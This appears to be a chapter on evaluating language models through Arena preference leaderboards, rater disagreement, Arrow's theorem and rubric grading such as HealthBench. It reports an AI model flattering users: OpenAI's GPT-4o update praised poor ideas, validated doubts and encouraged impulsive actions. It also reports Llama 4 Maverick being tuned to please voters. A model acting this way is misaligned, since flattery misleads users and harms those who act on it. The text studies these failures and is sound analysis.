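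The raw ranking therefore describes which models voters prefer as they are, while the controlled ranking estimates which they would prefer if the replies matched in length and markdown. Someone choosing a chatbot for the public may reasonably want the raw ranking, because the chatbot's users will see the formatting too. If a model ranks sixth on the raw list and eighteenth on the controlled one, much of its higher placing comes from presentation, and it would be sensible to read some of its replies before choosing it. Neither ranking corrects for confident false statements, since the formula has no term for accuracy.

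### Contests with known answers

Tasks with an answer key can show whether pairwise judgements follow accuracy. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) ranked the same models twice on five such benchmarks, first by accuracy and then by pairwise judgements. For the second ranking, they removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, collected free-text answers and showed them in pairs to a judge model that didn't have the answer key. The judge had to pick the answer it was more confident was correct. Remeli and Hardt then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to its choices to produce the ranking.

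They compared the two rankings by counting the pairs of models that came out in opposite orders. Zero means identical rankings, and random ordering would give about 50%. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as the judge, the results were:

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 12 | 6.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 7.4% |
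| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 13 | 7.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 10 | 8.9% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 20.0% |

On the first four, the rank correlation was above 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement. SimpleQA was the hardest for the judge, which could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself but still put 80% of the pairs in the right order. When Remeli and Hardt had the same judge mark each answer as correct or incorrect on its own, 38.2% of the pairs came out in the wrong order. A weak judge can apparently recognise the more plausible of two answers to a question it can't answer. Comparison had this advantage with three of the four weak judges they tried, but not with a strong one, OpenAI's o3, which did slightly better on average when it marked answers separately.

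When Remeli and Hardt also controlled for length, formatting and the judge's possible bias toward models from its own company, the rankings barely changed. A bias can sway many individual judgements without changing a ranking. If a judge favours bold text but every model uses about the same amount, the effect cancels out over thousands of comparisons. If the more accurate models also use more bold text, the bias even helps to rank them correctly.

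Something like this happened in the roughly 58% of comparisons where the judge could not choose on correctness because both answers were right or both were wrong. Rankings from those comparisons alone still put 84% of model pairs in the same order as accuracy did. Part of the explanation was a fault that Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model gives its final answer and then keeps repeating itself. Weaker models did this more often, and the judge penalized it.

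The researchers added echo to answers to show that it caused the judge's choices. When the two answers did not differ in correctness, o3, acting as the judge, picked the first one 65% of the time. Adding echo to the first answer lowered that to 29%, and adding it to the second raised it to 81%. When one answer was right and the other wrong, adding echo made no clear difference.

This is good evidence for preference as a measure, but it depends on echo being a useful clue, which it was because less accurate models happened to echo. A developer could stop a model repeating itself without making it more accurate, and the clue would then mislead. Remeli and Hardt did not test models trained to win comparisons, as models are when developers compete to top a leaderboard.

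The result also may not carry over to open-ended tasks. The judges were language models told to choose the correct answer, whereas Arena's voters are people who can vote on any grounds. Remeli and Hardt checked the judges against accuracy, which is only part of what makes a cover letter or a piece of advice good. The influence of echo also faded when one answer was right and the other wrong, because the judge could then decide based on correctness. Two acceptable cover letters don't differ in that way, so appearance may count for more. Style control produced large shifts on Arena and tiny ones in this experiment, which fits that explanation. Remeli and Hardt call it an open question whether pairwise rankings reflect correctness where no answer key exists.

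### Publishing the best of many variants

The remaining premise is about which outputs voters see. Near the end of development, a company usually has several candidate versions of a model. If it tests them all privately on Arena and publishes only the highest-rated one, the published rating will tend to be too high, even if every vote was sincere.

Luck alone can cause this. If a developer submits ten identical copies of a model under different names, their ratings will differ a little because each copy gets different prompts, opponents and voters. The copy with the highest rating was the luckiest, and its rating overstates the model's strength.

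*The Leaderboard Illusion* documented how common private testing had become. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The researchers collected votes between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. Many gave answers such as "Llama, trained by Meta". From these answers, the researchers counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, plus another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for questions about images. They found none from academic laboratories.

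They estimated the effect of choosing the best of N variants as roughly

σ × √(2 ln N), where σ² = σ_true² + σ_noise².

Here σ_true is the spread in the variants' real strengths and σ_noise is the typical error in a rating. With 3,000 votes per variant, σ_noise is about 6.3 points. If the variants are identical, σ_true is zero, and the formula gives a gain of about 18 points for the best of 50. This is somewhat high, since an exact calculation gives 14. If the variants differ, with a σ_true of 20 points, the paper's estimate of the gain is about 56 points.

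The study's best-known figure is much larger. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The size of that gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had to assume. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65. An appendix to the revised paper gives a gain of only 50 points for twenty variants, which implies a standard deviation of about 27. The simulation shows that the gain grows with the number of variants, but it can't establish how large the gain was in practice.

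Two small experiments on the real site give some idea of how much ratings can differ between submissions. The researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both serious candidates for release, which received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

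### Arena's reply

Arena objected that the simulation's spread was arbitrary and unrelated to the site's data. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrived. It also pointed out that the paper had left out the confidence intervals for the two identical copies, which overlapped and extended about 20 to 27 points either way.

Arena was right about the intervals. With errors that large, two identical models would differ by about 14 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not statistically significant. But a developer who publishes the higher of two such ratings is still taking advantage of chance.

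Arena and the paper gave similar estimates of how much luck adds to the best score among 50 identical variants, at 11 and 18 points respectively. They disagreed more about variants that really differ. In the paper's example, where σ_true is 20, about nine-tenths of the gain from picking the best variant is real, meaning that voters do prefer that variant. Collecting new votes removes only the tenth that comes from luck. Arena thinks this is how the leaderboard should work, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

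That defence works for a user who wants to know how much Arena's voters like the published model, but less well for someone comparing developers. If one company chooses from 27 variants and another submits only one, the first may rank higher even though its models are weaker on average, as a second simulation in the paper illustrates. Choosing among variants also makes the first two premises harder to rely on, because a company that picks the voters' favourite is selecting for whatever they like, including charm and padding as well as accuracy.

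Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought Arena's first response avoided the main issue. If companies can test dozens of models and withhold the lower scores, they have an incentive to game the ranking, and the public doesn't learn how often their attempts fail.

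The later rules address lucky scores but don't stop developers from picking their best-scoring variant. On 18 September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* introduced a "preliminary" label for any model tested anonymously before release, which stays until enough new votes arrive. Under the April 2026 policy, Arena still lets developers test several variants, sends them the results privately and sets no fixed limit on the number. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended a published limit, perhaps three variants at a time, and the permanent publication of every score.

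### Learning what voters like

Developers also learn from the votes and prompts that their models receive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Larger companies had more models on the site, and Arena showed some of their models more often. On one day, GPT-4.5 took part in 34% of the comparisons the researchers collected, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3% on any day. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

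To measure the effect of such data, the researchers trained versions of one model on different mixtures and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style prompts graded by a judge model. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so the experiment can't show how many points the training would add on the live leaderboard. It does show that a model can get much better at Arena-style prompts without learning more of what MMLU tests.

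Arena now sells the developers it ranks detailed analyses of how their models perform with its users. This business had annualised revenue of $100 million by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported in October that investors had valued the company at $3.1 billion.

### Llama 4 on Arena

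In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick went straight to second place on Arena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes the confusion that followed, as users who tried Maverick found it no better than models ranked below it. They were using the public release, while Arena had ranked a different, experimental version that Meta had "optimized for conversationality".

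Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to suit human preferences, and that Meta's reading of the rules was not what Arena expected from developers (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons so that people could judge the replies for themselves, and added the public version of the model to the site.

The experimental Maverick's replies make it easy to see what voters responded to. Surge AI describes it answering "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emoji, but no simple answer. When Arena controlled for tone, emoji and formatting, this version was one of the models that fell. Voters may still have sincerely preferred its replies. The clearest failure was in sampling, because people applied the rating to a different model from the one voters had rated.

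Arena's present policy lets a developer release a model on Arena up to two weeks before making it available elsewhere, but the developer must first confirm in writing that the Arena and public versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

### When developers train on approval

A leaderboard that favors the wrong qualities misleads its readers, but training on the same kind of signal can change how a model behaves for everyone who uses it. Developers commonly train chatbots with a reward, a number that is higher for responses people are expected to like, and adjust the model so that its responses score higher. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to replies that took the user's side. Even if people prefer flattery only slightly, training on that preference can produce a model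 that flatters them routinely.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users soon noticed that it praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. On 2 May the company said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Among other changes, the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs data probably increased the flattery because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI made the changes at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the buttons alone.

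Before OpenAI released the update, the standard evaluations looked good, and people seemed to like the new version in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the other results. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured whether users liked the model, and a flattering model does well on that measure.

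## When human judges disagree

Two people who see the same pair of replies often choose differently, just as two maintainers may disagree about the same pull request. OpenAI's trial treated users as a single judge whose approval the company could measure, and a leaderboard that gives each model one strength score makes a similar simplification. How an evaluator should handle disagreement depends on how much people disagree and why.

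### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is hard to interpret on its own, because raters who paid no attention to the items would still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each rater gave each verdict as often as before but without looking at the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

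Suppose two raters each pick the first reply half the time and agree on 70% of pairs. If they chose independently, both would pick the first reply 25% of the time and both would pick the second 25% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.40.

Human raters can do much better than that on narrow questions. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) graded models' written answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against lists of yes-or-no criteria. On a sample of 200 criteria, two human reviewers agreed 94.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 69%, the rate expected if each reviewer gave one of the two verdicts 81% of the time. With verdicts that lopsided, a raw agreement of 70% would give a kappa of only about 0.02.

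One of the paper's example questions is about the role of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, in muscle contraction. The three criteria are that the answer says ATP provides energy, mentions the separation of the cross-bridges between two proteins, and names the proteins. An answer that leaves out only the separation meets two of them and scores 6.67 out of 10. The reviewers only have to check whether each point is in the text. Someone comparing two cover letters also has to decide which qualities matter and how much, and raters can disagree about both.

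A language model split the official answer into criteria that all count equally, so the reviewers don't decide what to grade or how much each part matters. A biologist who thinks the separation is the whole point of the question might give the answer 3 out of 10, but could still agree with the other reviewer on all three criteria. The high kappa therefore shows that people can apply these criteria consistently, at least on the 11 sub-questions in the sample, but not that they would agree on which answer is best.

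### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from error. A rater may prefer the firmer of two letters to a landlord, then change the verdict after learning that it cites the wrong notice period. In other cases, called indeterminacy, more than one verdict is defensible. A dry joke may come across as rude or friendly, and a careful rater could accept either reading. People can also have lasting differences in values or needs. A religious person and a secular one may want different words of comfort after a death, and neither will change their mind after rereading the replies.

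Vote totals look the same in all three cases. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the data, such as who the person is, which goal they had in mind or a momentary lapse. The Bradley–Terry model treats all of it as random variation around one set of strengths.

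Asking the same people again separates some of these causes. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer reply A and 40 prefer reply B. If everyone has a settled preference, nearly all of them will give the same verdict a month later. If each person instead picks at random, with a 60% chance of choosing A, only about 52% will (0.6² + 0.4²). Either way, the totals will be about 60 to 40 both times.

When a rater changes their verdict, the cause could be error or indeterminacy, so the evaluator has to ask why. A rater who says "I missed the wrong date" has corrected an error, while one who ticks both answers when allowed to tick several is reporting indeterminacy. A repeated verdict is weaker evidence, because people can make the same mistake twice. It helps to point out factual errors in the replies before asking again.

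Comparing groups can then show who holds the lasting preferences. Suppose 60% of judges prefer A, and half the judges are tenants and half are landlords. If 90% of tenants but 30% of landlords prefer A, much of the disagreement follows from people's circumstances. If both groups split 60 to 40, being a tenant or a landlord doesn't explain the disagreement, though individuals may still differ for other lasting reasons.

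Evaluators can't run these tests on Arena's votes, because each visitor writes a new prompt and usually nobody else judges the same pair of replies. To learn why people disagree, an evaluator has to pay several people to judge the same items.

### When several verdicts are defensible

Indeterminacy is a particular problem when evaluators use human ratings to choose a judge model. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of collecting ratings. In a forced choice, a rater who is asked whether a comment is toxic must answer yes or no. With a response set, the rater ticks every answer that seems reasonable, which can include both yes and no.

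When raters must choose one answer, the results don't show how many would have accepted either, and adding more raters doesn't recover that information. Suppose 35% of raters say a comment is toxic and 65% say it isn't. Each rater may think only one answer is reasonable. But the split would be the same if 20% accepted only "toxic", 50% accepted only "not toxic", and 30% accepted both and divided evenly when forced to choose. In that case, 50% of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable answer, not 35%. A website that removes any comment that at least half of raters think could reasonably be called toxic would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second.

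Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that its instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem right. Here, it would be enough to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable.

The missing information can make a good judge model look bad. Suppose a model and a group of people consider the same comments borderline, but when they have to choose, the people answer "not toxic" and the model answers "toxic". They will disagree on every borderline comment even though they judge the comments the same way. Models do differ in how they settle such cases. When models judged whether summaries were fluent, one would also have accepted "fluent" in about 10% of the cases where it answered "not fluent", and another in 53%.

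Guerdan and colleagues tested eight judge models on toxic comments. Mistral Small ranked seventh when they compared forced choices but first when they compared response sets. In the final version of the paper, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by the usual forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

That figure is a worst case, and it partly depends on a simulation. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would have accepted a second answer, and they tried a range of values. Comparing the full distributions of forced choices worked nearly as well as comparing response sets when this was rare, but the usual methods did much worse when it was common. Collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100 items recovered most of the benefit,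 so the remedy needs fairly little extra rating, although ticking every reasonable answer may take raters more thought than picking one.

### Differences within countries

Better instructions cannot settle a disagreement about values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured differences in values among 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and chose among four replies to each. The researchers prepared three replies that differed in values, two taking opposite sides and one balanced. The fourth was a Llama model's default reply.

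The main analysis used two scales from research on global values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. In every country, most people's choices averaged near the middle, but a substantial share fell in each of the four corners. Some of that spread is due to chance, because only about 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned these two scales. The replies were written to bring out differences in values, so the survey does not show how often ordinary replies would divide people as much.

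The study also tested 21 language models on the same requests. Their English replies almost always fell in the secular and self-expressive region, which contained only 41% of people's scores. Among sets of four replies from the same model, only 15% included a traditional reply and 30% included one that stressed security. If every reply is secular, the votes cannot show that some people wanted a religious one. Raters may therefore agree only because the replies do not differ in the ways that divide people.

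When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values, those shares rose to 60% and 53%. They used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts. Two earlier datasets, HH and PRISM, had only one person judge the replies to each prompt, so they can't show whether people disagree about the same replies.

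### Majorities that form a cycle

Lasting differences can leave a group without any consistent ranking, even if every member has one. Suppose three equal groups rank three responses like this:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each response wins one comparison and loses the other, both by two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

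A Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of votes on each pair gives A, B and C the same strength, since each wins half its comparisons overall. It predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, but the real rates are all 67% or 33%. Everyone has a definite preference, but a reader who saw the three-way tie would conclude that people have none.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that no other set of scores could reproduce these preferences. It also shows that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so an evaluator only needs to check sets of three responses.

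The same pattern occurs when the "voters" are measurements. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranks models on formal logic questions by accuracy, speed and brevity. For accuracy the order was GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5. For speed it was Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and for brevity GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5. These are the three rankings in the table above, with GPT-4 as A, Qwen1.5 as B and GPT-3.5 as C. Gordienko and colleagues searched different sets of three metrics and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in the MMLU test. So one person who compares replies by counting which wins on more qualities can also end up with a cycle.

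A cycle in real votes does not prove that people have different values, because inconsistent judges can also produce one. Even a single judge model's choices often form cycles, especially if the model is weak, according to research reviewed in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026).

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings, so it is natural to look for a better one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method has to give up something. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets it out, the theorem concerns a fixed set of alternatives and a finite number of people, each of whom ranks all the alternatives, with ties allowed. If there are more than two alternatives and at least two people, no method of combining the rankings meets all five of these conditions:

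- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the result puts x above y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose strict preferences the result always follows, whatever the others prefer.
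- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of x and y in the result depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

Majority voting on each pair fails the social ordering condition, as the cycle shows, while a Bradley–Terry leaderboard fails the independence condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs, the fitted model ranks competitors by Borda score, so each competitor's rank depends on its average win rate against all the others.

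In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B's average win rate against the other candidates is 89% and A's is 78%, so B comes first. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B's average falls to 67% and A comes first, although nobody has changed their preference between A and B. The first voter likes A best, and so has a reason to lie about where B ranks.

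Adding a model to the comparison can have a similar effect. When Gordienko and colleagues averaged models' ranks on accuracy, speed and brevity for a history test, Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than any model already ranked. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of those two, only Claude dropped a place on speed, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead of it overall. Additions like this reversed the order of existing models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

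A leaderboard's designers could keep independence by giving up another condition. They could publish only the head-to-head results, which gives up the single ranking, or adopt one expert's ranking, which makes the expert a dictator in Arrow's sense. They could also assume that some combinations of preferences never occur. If users disagree only about length, and each likes a reply less the further it is from their own ideal length, majorities among an odd number of users cannot form a cycle. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and in 1,426 of them the metrics fitted this pattern in every MMLU subject. People's preferences may fit it less well, since Zhang and colleagues found wide differences on two scales at once.

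### How grades avoid the theorem

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, and grades contain more information. The three groups from the cycle might grade the responses out of 10 as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Group 3 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Median | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Mean | 6.3 | 7.7 | 5.0 |

Each group's ranking is the same as before, but B now comes first because every group finds it at least fairly good. With an odd number of raters, ranking by the median grade meets all five of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Removing C would not change the medians of A and B.

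This works only if raters grade each response against a fixed standard. If they instead always gave 10 to the best available response, removing C would lead groups 1 and 3 to raise A to 10 and group 2 to raise B to 10. The medians would then be 10 for A and 8 for B, which reverses their order.

Grades also need to mean roughly the same thing to different raters. The median requires only an agreed order of grades, such as "poor", "acceptable" and "good". The mean requires cardinal ratings that are comparable between people, so that one person's two-point gain can offset another's two-point loss. Arrow excluded strength of preference from his framework because he thought such comparisons made no sense. Even when grades are comparable, using them can mean overruling a majority. Here, B has the highest median, but two of the three groups prefer A.

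### What to do about disagreement

Averaging works well when disagreement comes from independent errors, because the errors tend to cancel out as more people vote. It also gives readers a single ranking. But it can favor the majority over a minority with different needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users get slightly better answers, but those who need the grant may not find out how to pay for college.

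Pairwise totals may not reveal that a large minority exists. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) constructs two populations with identical head-to-head results for six models. In one, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the other, ten small groups have varied rankings. Bradley–Terry puts a, b and c on top in both cases. This top three includes everyone's favourite in the second population, but in the first it consists of the three models that 40% of people like least.

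An evaluator could instead report the spread of opinion, such as the share of raters who chose each verdict. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly train a model to predict a range of scores for each response rather than a single score. A wide range suggests that hidden context may matter, though it does not identify the cause. Reporting the spread requires several ratings per item, and with ten raters per prompt instead of one, the same budget covers a tenth as many prompts. Anyone choosing a model must also still decide whose opinion counts.

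Separate rankings for each group are more useful to a reader who belongs to one of the groups, but they need more data. Dividing the votes equally among five groups makes each confidence interval about 2.2 times as wide (√5). Someone also has to choose the groups and ask voters for personal information. Country would be an easy choice, but people within each country differed so much in Zhang and colleagues' survey that a national ranking would still misrepresent many of them.

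Haghtalab and colleagues propose a single ranked list that represents large groups without defining them. Their standard, called local stability, is that no more than 1/k of users should prefer any one model outside the top k to every model in it. In the first population, the top three models break this rule because 40% of people, more than a third, prefer f to a, b and c. Moving f into the top three would fix that, but a high rank would no longer mean that a model is good on average, since 60% of people like f least.

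Their method cannot guarantee the full standard. For a chosen set of k models, the proven limit on the share of dissatisfied users is roughly 16/k, which exceeds 100% for a top ten and so guarantees nothing. The method did better than its guarantee in experiments based on Arena data, where the Bradley–Terry ranking sometimes broke the rule. The method also needs more comparisons from each user as k grows, but early Arena voters cast fewer than three votes on average.

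Personalisation goes furthest in accommodating disagreement, by ranking models or adapting replies for each individual. It can reflect lasting differences that no group label captures, but it needs many judgements from each person. The median contributor to Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, and few users would make that many unpaid. A buyer choosing one model for a thousand employees also can't base the choice on rankings made for one person.

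A system that learns what one person likes may also learn to agree with that person. The evidence on this is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that people rate replies more highly when the replies take their side. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined 3,144 English choices from Community Alignment in which the user had made a claim, and found almost no such tendency. The chosen reply was more agreeable than a rejected one in 16.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%. Training on these choices would therefore do little to teach a model to flatter users. Other users' choices may be less balanced, and a system that adapts to one person could still learn that that person enjoys agreement.

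## Grading with scales and rubrics

Grades avoid the problem in Arrow's theorem only if their meaning stays fixed, which is hard to guarantee on a scale from 1 to 10. In ELITR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of questions about meeting transcripts, GPT-4, an expert and crowd workers scored the same answers on the same ten-point scale. One model's answers averaged 6.7 from GPT-4, 6.2 from the expert and 5.8 from the crowd workers. All three ranked the models in the same order, but a 6.7 from GPT-4 may describe the same quality of work as a 5.8 from the crowd workers.

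Graders' standards also drift. Someone who has just read ten excellent cover letters may give a decent one a 5, but might have given it a 7 after ten poor ones. An evaluator can catch this by slipping a few already graded letters back into the pile.

A fine scale can also be less precise than it looks. On ELITR-Bench, GPT-4's grades distinguished only three groups of answers, those that the expert had graded 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. An answer that the expert gave a 6 could get much the same grade from GPT-4 as one that the expert gave a 10. The crowd workers' average grades rose more steadily with the expert's, so people could detect differences that GPT-4 missed.

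Newer judge models may distinguish more levels, but the finding still influences how researchers design scales. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026) cites it as the reason for grading answers from 0 to 2. Even with this scale, the judge model and the human rater agreed on the best of three systems but ranked the other two in opposite order. A coarse scale also can't separate good responses from excellent ones if both get the top grade.

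### From criteria to a score

Building and using a rubric usually takes five steps:

1. Someone lists what a good response should contain or do. The writer may be an expert, such as a doctor, or a language model working from official answers or examples.
2. The writer gives each criterion a weight, so that important ones count for more.
3. The writer may add faults, such as recommending a dangerous dose, with negative points.
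4. A person or a judge model decides whether the response meets each criterion.
5. A program adds up the points.

Let w_k be the weight of criterion k, and let s_k be 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. When all the weights are positive, the score is

score = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k,

which is the form that Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, use.

Suppose an evaluator grades two replies on accuracy (worth 5 points), completeness (3) and tone (2). Reply A is accurate and has the right tone, so it scores 7. Reply B is accurate and complete, so it scores 8 and wins. A second evaluator agrees on which criteria each reply meets but thinks tone matters more, so she makes completeness worth 1 point and tone worth 4. Reply A now wins by 9 to 6. Since both replies are accurate, the winner depends only on whether tone or completeness is worth more.

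With the original weights, an inaccurate reply that is complete and has the right tone scores 5, the same as an accurate reply with neither quality. An evaluator who objects to that can make accuracy mandatory or require a minimum score. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 criteria each, gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than ten of them.

Evaluators treat negative points in different ways. OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench Professional divides a response's net points by the positive points available, as Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, explain. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead gives credit for each fault that a response avoids, and divides by the total of all the weights, ignoring their signs. The table compares them for a rubric with two positive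 criteria, worth 6 and 4, and one fault worth −5:

| Response | Net points | Credit for avoiding faults |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the 6-point criterion, avoids the fault | 6/10 = 0.60 | 11/15 = 0.73 |
| Meets the 6-point criterion, commits the fault | 1/10 = 0.10 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| Blank | 0/10 = 0 | 5/15 = 0.33 |

Both formulas put the responses to any one request in the same order. But a blank response earns a third of the marks under one formula and nothing under the other, so scores from different formulas aren't comparable.

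Criteria can be general or specific to a task. An evaluator can write a general criterion, such as "Is well organised", once and use it for almost any request. A specific one, such as "Says that the tenant must get two months' notice", suits only one request, but a judge can check it with much less room for opinion.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well models handle conversations about health. It contains 5,000 conversations, largely generated by language models. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for them, with a median of 11 per conversation, and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 checks whether a response meets each one.

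*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces the grading instructions that GPT-4.1 receives, which include two rules meant to prevent easy mistakes. If a criterion has several parts, the response must satisfy all of them, unless the parts are only examples. If a criterion describes a fault, "met" means the response has the fault, so a good response should not meet it.

Physicians wrote most of the criteria to fit one conversation each, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench questions to test Google's AI summaries, reports that of 3,474 HealthBench criteria, about 85% were specific to one conversation and 30% described something to avoid.

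To check GPT-4.1's grading against physicians', OpenAI collected 60,896 physician verdicts on whether responses met the consensus criteria. It measured agreement using macro F1, which is the average of an F1 score for "met" and one for "not met". The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that physicians agreed with and the share of physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also gave. The score for "not met" is calculated the same way. Averaging the two matters because a grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of the physicians' verdicts, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* got 0.707 when it repeated the check on a sample.

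Physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them at similar rates. GPT-4.1 is therefore a reasonable substitute for one more physician, but a single physician's verdict may be wrong. This comparison covered only the consensus criteria, while most of the benchmark's criteria are specific to one conversation.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines the 22.5% of cases in which physicians disagreed. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so yes-or-no criteria seem to avoid much of the trouble that strict and lenient graders cause on a ten-point scale. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the rest came from the particular case or from chance. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical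 uncertainty made no difference. Describing the patient more fully might therefore help, but only a little, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained about 3% of the variation.

*GAPS* (2025) objects that the people who wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria gave no clear reason for prioritizing one point over another, and did not formally link the criteria to medical evidence. It instead generates criteria from clinical guidelines. Readers can then check each criterion's source, but someone still has to choose the guidelines and decide how much each recommendation counts.

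### HealthBench Professional

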